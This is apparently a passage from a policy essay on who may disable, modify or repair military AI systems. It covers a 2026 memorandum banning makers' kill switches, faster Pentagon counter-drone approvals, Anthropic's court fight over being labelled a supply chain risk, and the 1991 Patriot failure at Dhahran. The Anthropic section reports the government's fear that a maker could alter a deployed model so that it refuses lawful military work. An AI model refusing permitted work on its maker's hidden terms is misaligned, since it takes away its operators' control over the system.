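On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that deals with the maker's powers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to make sure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

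The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the summary accompanying the memorandum, is broader than the memorandum. It states that "no entity, commercial or otherwise" may be able to disable, degrade or modify such a system without prior approval. Read literally, that would include a sergeant who switches off an autonomous sentry. The memorandum covers only companies and adversaries, and only material modifications, so commanders keep whatever powers the military's own rules give them.

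Under the memorandum, an agency would also have to act if a gun's maker had kept a way to change it after fielding, even if the maker had never used it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches". Agencies are to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly violated the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

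There is a strong case for the ban. Soldiers can't plan around a gun that might stop working because of a legal dispute, and an enemy who broke into the maker's network could use any remote switch he found there. But the memorandum assigns "knowledge and approval" to "the Federal Government" without identifying which official must answer when a company asks.

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of rushing the update, and asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited the human judgement of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security suggested improvements to the directive's definitions. By early December, three months after the deadline,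 there was no public sign of a new directive. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, though it did publish the 2023 version, which remains the best public guide to the rules.

### Quicker approvals and a proposed record of failures

Hegseth has meanwhile sped up approvals for counter-drone weapons. Some are autonomous, and others fire only when a person decides to. Under a memo he signed on 28 September 2026, the services may review a weapon's safety only once for each setup and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the Pentagon announcement *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

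Much of this is sensible, because if five bases want the same device for the same job, the fifth safety review is unlikely to find anything that the first four missed. The exception is harder to apply to an update. Officials use a review to find out whether a change creates a new risk, but under the memo they need to know that before they can order another one. An engineer can often make a good guess about an edited line of code. But a retrained model's side effects show up only in tests, so the safest course would be to treat every retraining as a material change.

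The memo also makes refusing a request more trouble than approving it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a refusal needs a signed explanation, and that a request left unanswered for 30 days goes to the secretary's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a corrected copy dated 5 November, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". These records go to a task force responsible for both getting counter-drone weapons into use and coordinating their safety reviews. Commanders are supposed to weigh the risk of using a weapon as well as the risk of waiting, but no one is required to report an approval that came too soon.

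The same pressure could be useful after a death. If a crew were waiting for a safer version of its weapon, somebody could record that delay as a risk of inaction too. But the memo is about requests to use weapons, not to repair them.

Congress might give reviewers better evidence through a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. According to Liang, the bill would create an incident repository to track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also write the directive's review process into law, which would make the process harder to abolish because a defence secretary could no longer end it by rewriting the directive.

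As of early December, there was no public sign that the proposed repository had become law. The House committee's version of the bill has less detail and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon was still planning in early December to work with Congress on powers for a new autonomous warfare command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

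### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has tested in court how far the government can go in acting on its distrust of a manufacturer. Its AI model, Claude, is not a weapon and was part of a decision-support system in Maven, but the arguments in that case would also apply to the company that built the sentries.

According to Anthropic, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March 2026, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Klare (2026), in *U.S.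 Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, connects the June memorandum to this dispute because officials seemed determined to stop other companies from setting such limits.

The government argued that a company that trains restrictions into its model might alter it further, perhaps during an operation, to refuse work the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary. Anthropic answered that it can't access or change a model once the military has deployed it.

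The two sides were partly talking about different powers. Anthropic's answer is about who can install a new version. If the company can't reach the deployed model, it can only offer a new version, and the Pentagon can refuse it and keep the old one. That addresses the fear of sabotage in the middle of a battle, but not whatever the company trained into the version the Pentagon has already accepted, or into the next version, which the Pentagon will eventually want.

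Two courts then ruled differently, partly because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under a law on sabotage by an "adversary". The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim". According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no "articulable basis" for believing that it would sabotage its model.

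On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers risks from "any person", hostile or not. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company "might manipulate Claude’s design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law treated honest and open restrictions as a supply chain risk.

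The majority's worry about new versions has some merit. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Officials can't read a model's weights as they would read a rule, so they may approve an update without knowing everything it will do. But that is true of every supplier's models, so it is a reason to test them all thoroughly. It is only a weak reason to exclude the one company that announced its limits, because commanders can plan around restrictions they know about.

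The ruling could also discourage companies from adding safety features. A company that trained the sentry's classifier to hold fire whenever its confidence was low would be adding its own restriction to the weapon. If a court might call that restriction a supply chain risk, the company has a reason to leave it out unless the army asks for it. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading presumptively covers every government contractor. That may be an exaggeration, since most contractors have no dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions built into their products.

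Both rulings currently stand, so the broader ban is blocked while the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the other case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had made no public decision on the request by early December.

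### When the maker finds a lethal fault

Suppose the engineer who found the problem with hoes works for an American company. Under the June memorandum, she can't install her new classifier without approval, and her company isn't supposed to be able to switch the guns off, so she can only tell the government and wait.

The memorandum doesn't require the company to report the fault, and it gives the government no deadline for responding. It defines "AI incident response" to include fixing a system and recovering from a malfunction, but the public text never uses the term again. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may cover how to respond.

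In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over defective designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. A company that finds a fault therefore has a legal reason to warn the government, but once it has done so, it has much less reason to make sure that anyone acts on the warning.

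The company may also be tempted to call the repair an improvement and put it in the next scheduled release, which would attract fewer questions. Or it could decide that the change isn't "material" and install it quietly, if it still has access. Either way, the army wouldn't learn that a fault had made its sentries shoot people, and would have no reason to look again at earlier deaths.

Approval is still worth some delay, because a bad repair can kill more people than the fault it was meant to fix. At the rate assumed earlier, the sixty sentries make one such error every 42 weeks, so a four-week review allows about 0.095 errors. Suppose that without a review there is a probability $p$ that the update contains a defect which kills one person a week until somebody notices and reverses it four weeks later. If the review would catch that defect, it saves lives on average when

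$$4p > 0.095, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 2.4\%$$

A one-line edit to the threshold might well be safer than that, though a retrained classifier might not be. The army can largely avoid both risks by disarming the guns during the review, if it has enough soldiers to guard the depots.

A better rule would bar the maker from altering or disabling a fielded weapon on its own authority, but require someone to respond to the faults it reports. The rule might give the maker a day to report a lethal fault, and a named officer three more days to disarm the weapon, approve the repair or refuse it in writing. An outside reviewer would receive each refusal.

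Civilian law gives makers more freedom to repair their products and more responsibility for doing so. An American car company that finds a safety defect must tell the federal regulator within five working days and repair the cars for free, and the regulator can order a recall if the company won't start one. The company doesn't need the regulator's permission to send out a software fix first, as Waymo apparently did with its school-bus update. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. While a maker still controls a product, it can be liable under the directive for a defective update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. A maker has little of that control if the army has locked it out of the sentries it built, so whoever can approve the repair should be responsible for leaving the fault in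 place.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Even prompt approval doesn't help if the repair arrives too late. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A nearby Patriot battery was meant to stop the missile but failed to track it. Like the Patriots of 2003, the battery ran on hand-written code and did not learn. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, explained the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

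Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and to predict where a missile would be next, it had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. Over 100 hours, roughly how long the battery had been running, this comes to

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

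A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The auditors calculated that the radar was searching 687 metres from the right place. It found nothing there, so the system didn't treat the Scud as a target.

The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the radar's aim had begun to drift after only eight hours of continuous use. Programmers had a corrected version of the software ready by 16 February, only five days later. But it had to travel to the batteries by air and road during the war, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck.

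Field commanders had made the fault harder to find. Portable recorders were available to collect data from American batteries, but the commanders chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. That fear was reasonable when missiles were arriving, but without the recordings the Army had to learn about the fault from the Israelis.

An army today could send the same correction over a network in minutes. Approval would then be the slowest step, and a two-week review would do as much harm as the delay in delivering the correction by truck and aircraft did in 1991.

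Restarting the computer could have protected the soldiers at Dhahran without any new software, because it set the clock back to zero and took only a minute or two. On 21 February the Patriot office sent the batteries a warning that "very long run times" could throw off the radar's aim, but it didn't say how long was too long. Army officials told the auditors they had assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long without a break. An instruction to restart the computer every eight hours would have kept the error small, and sending it would not have required authority to change the weapon.
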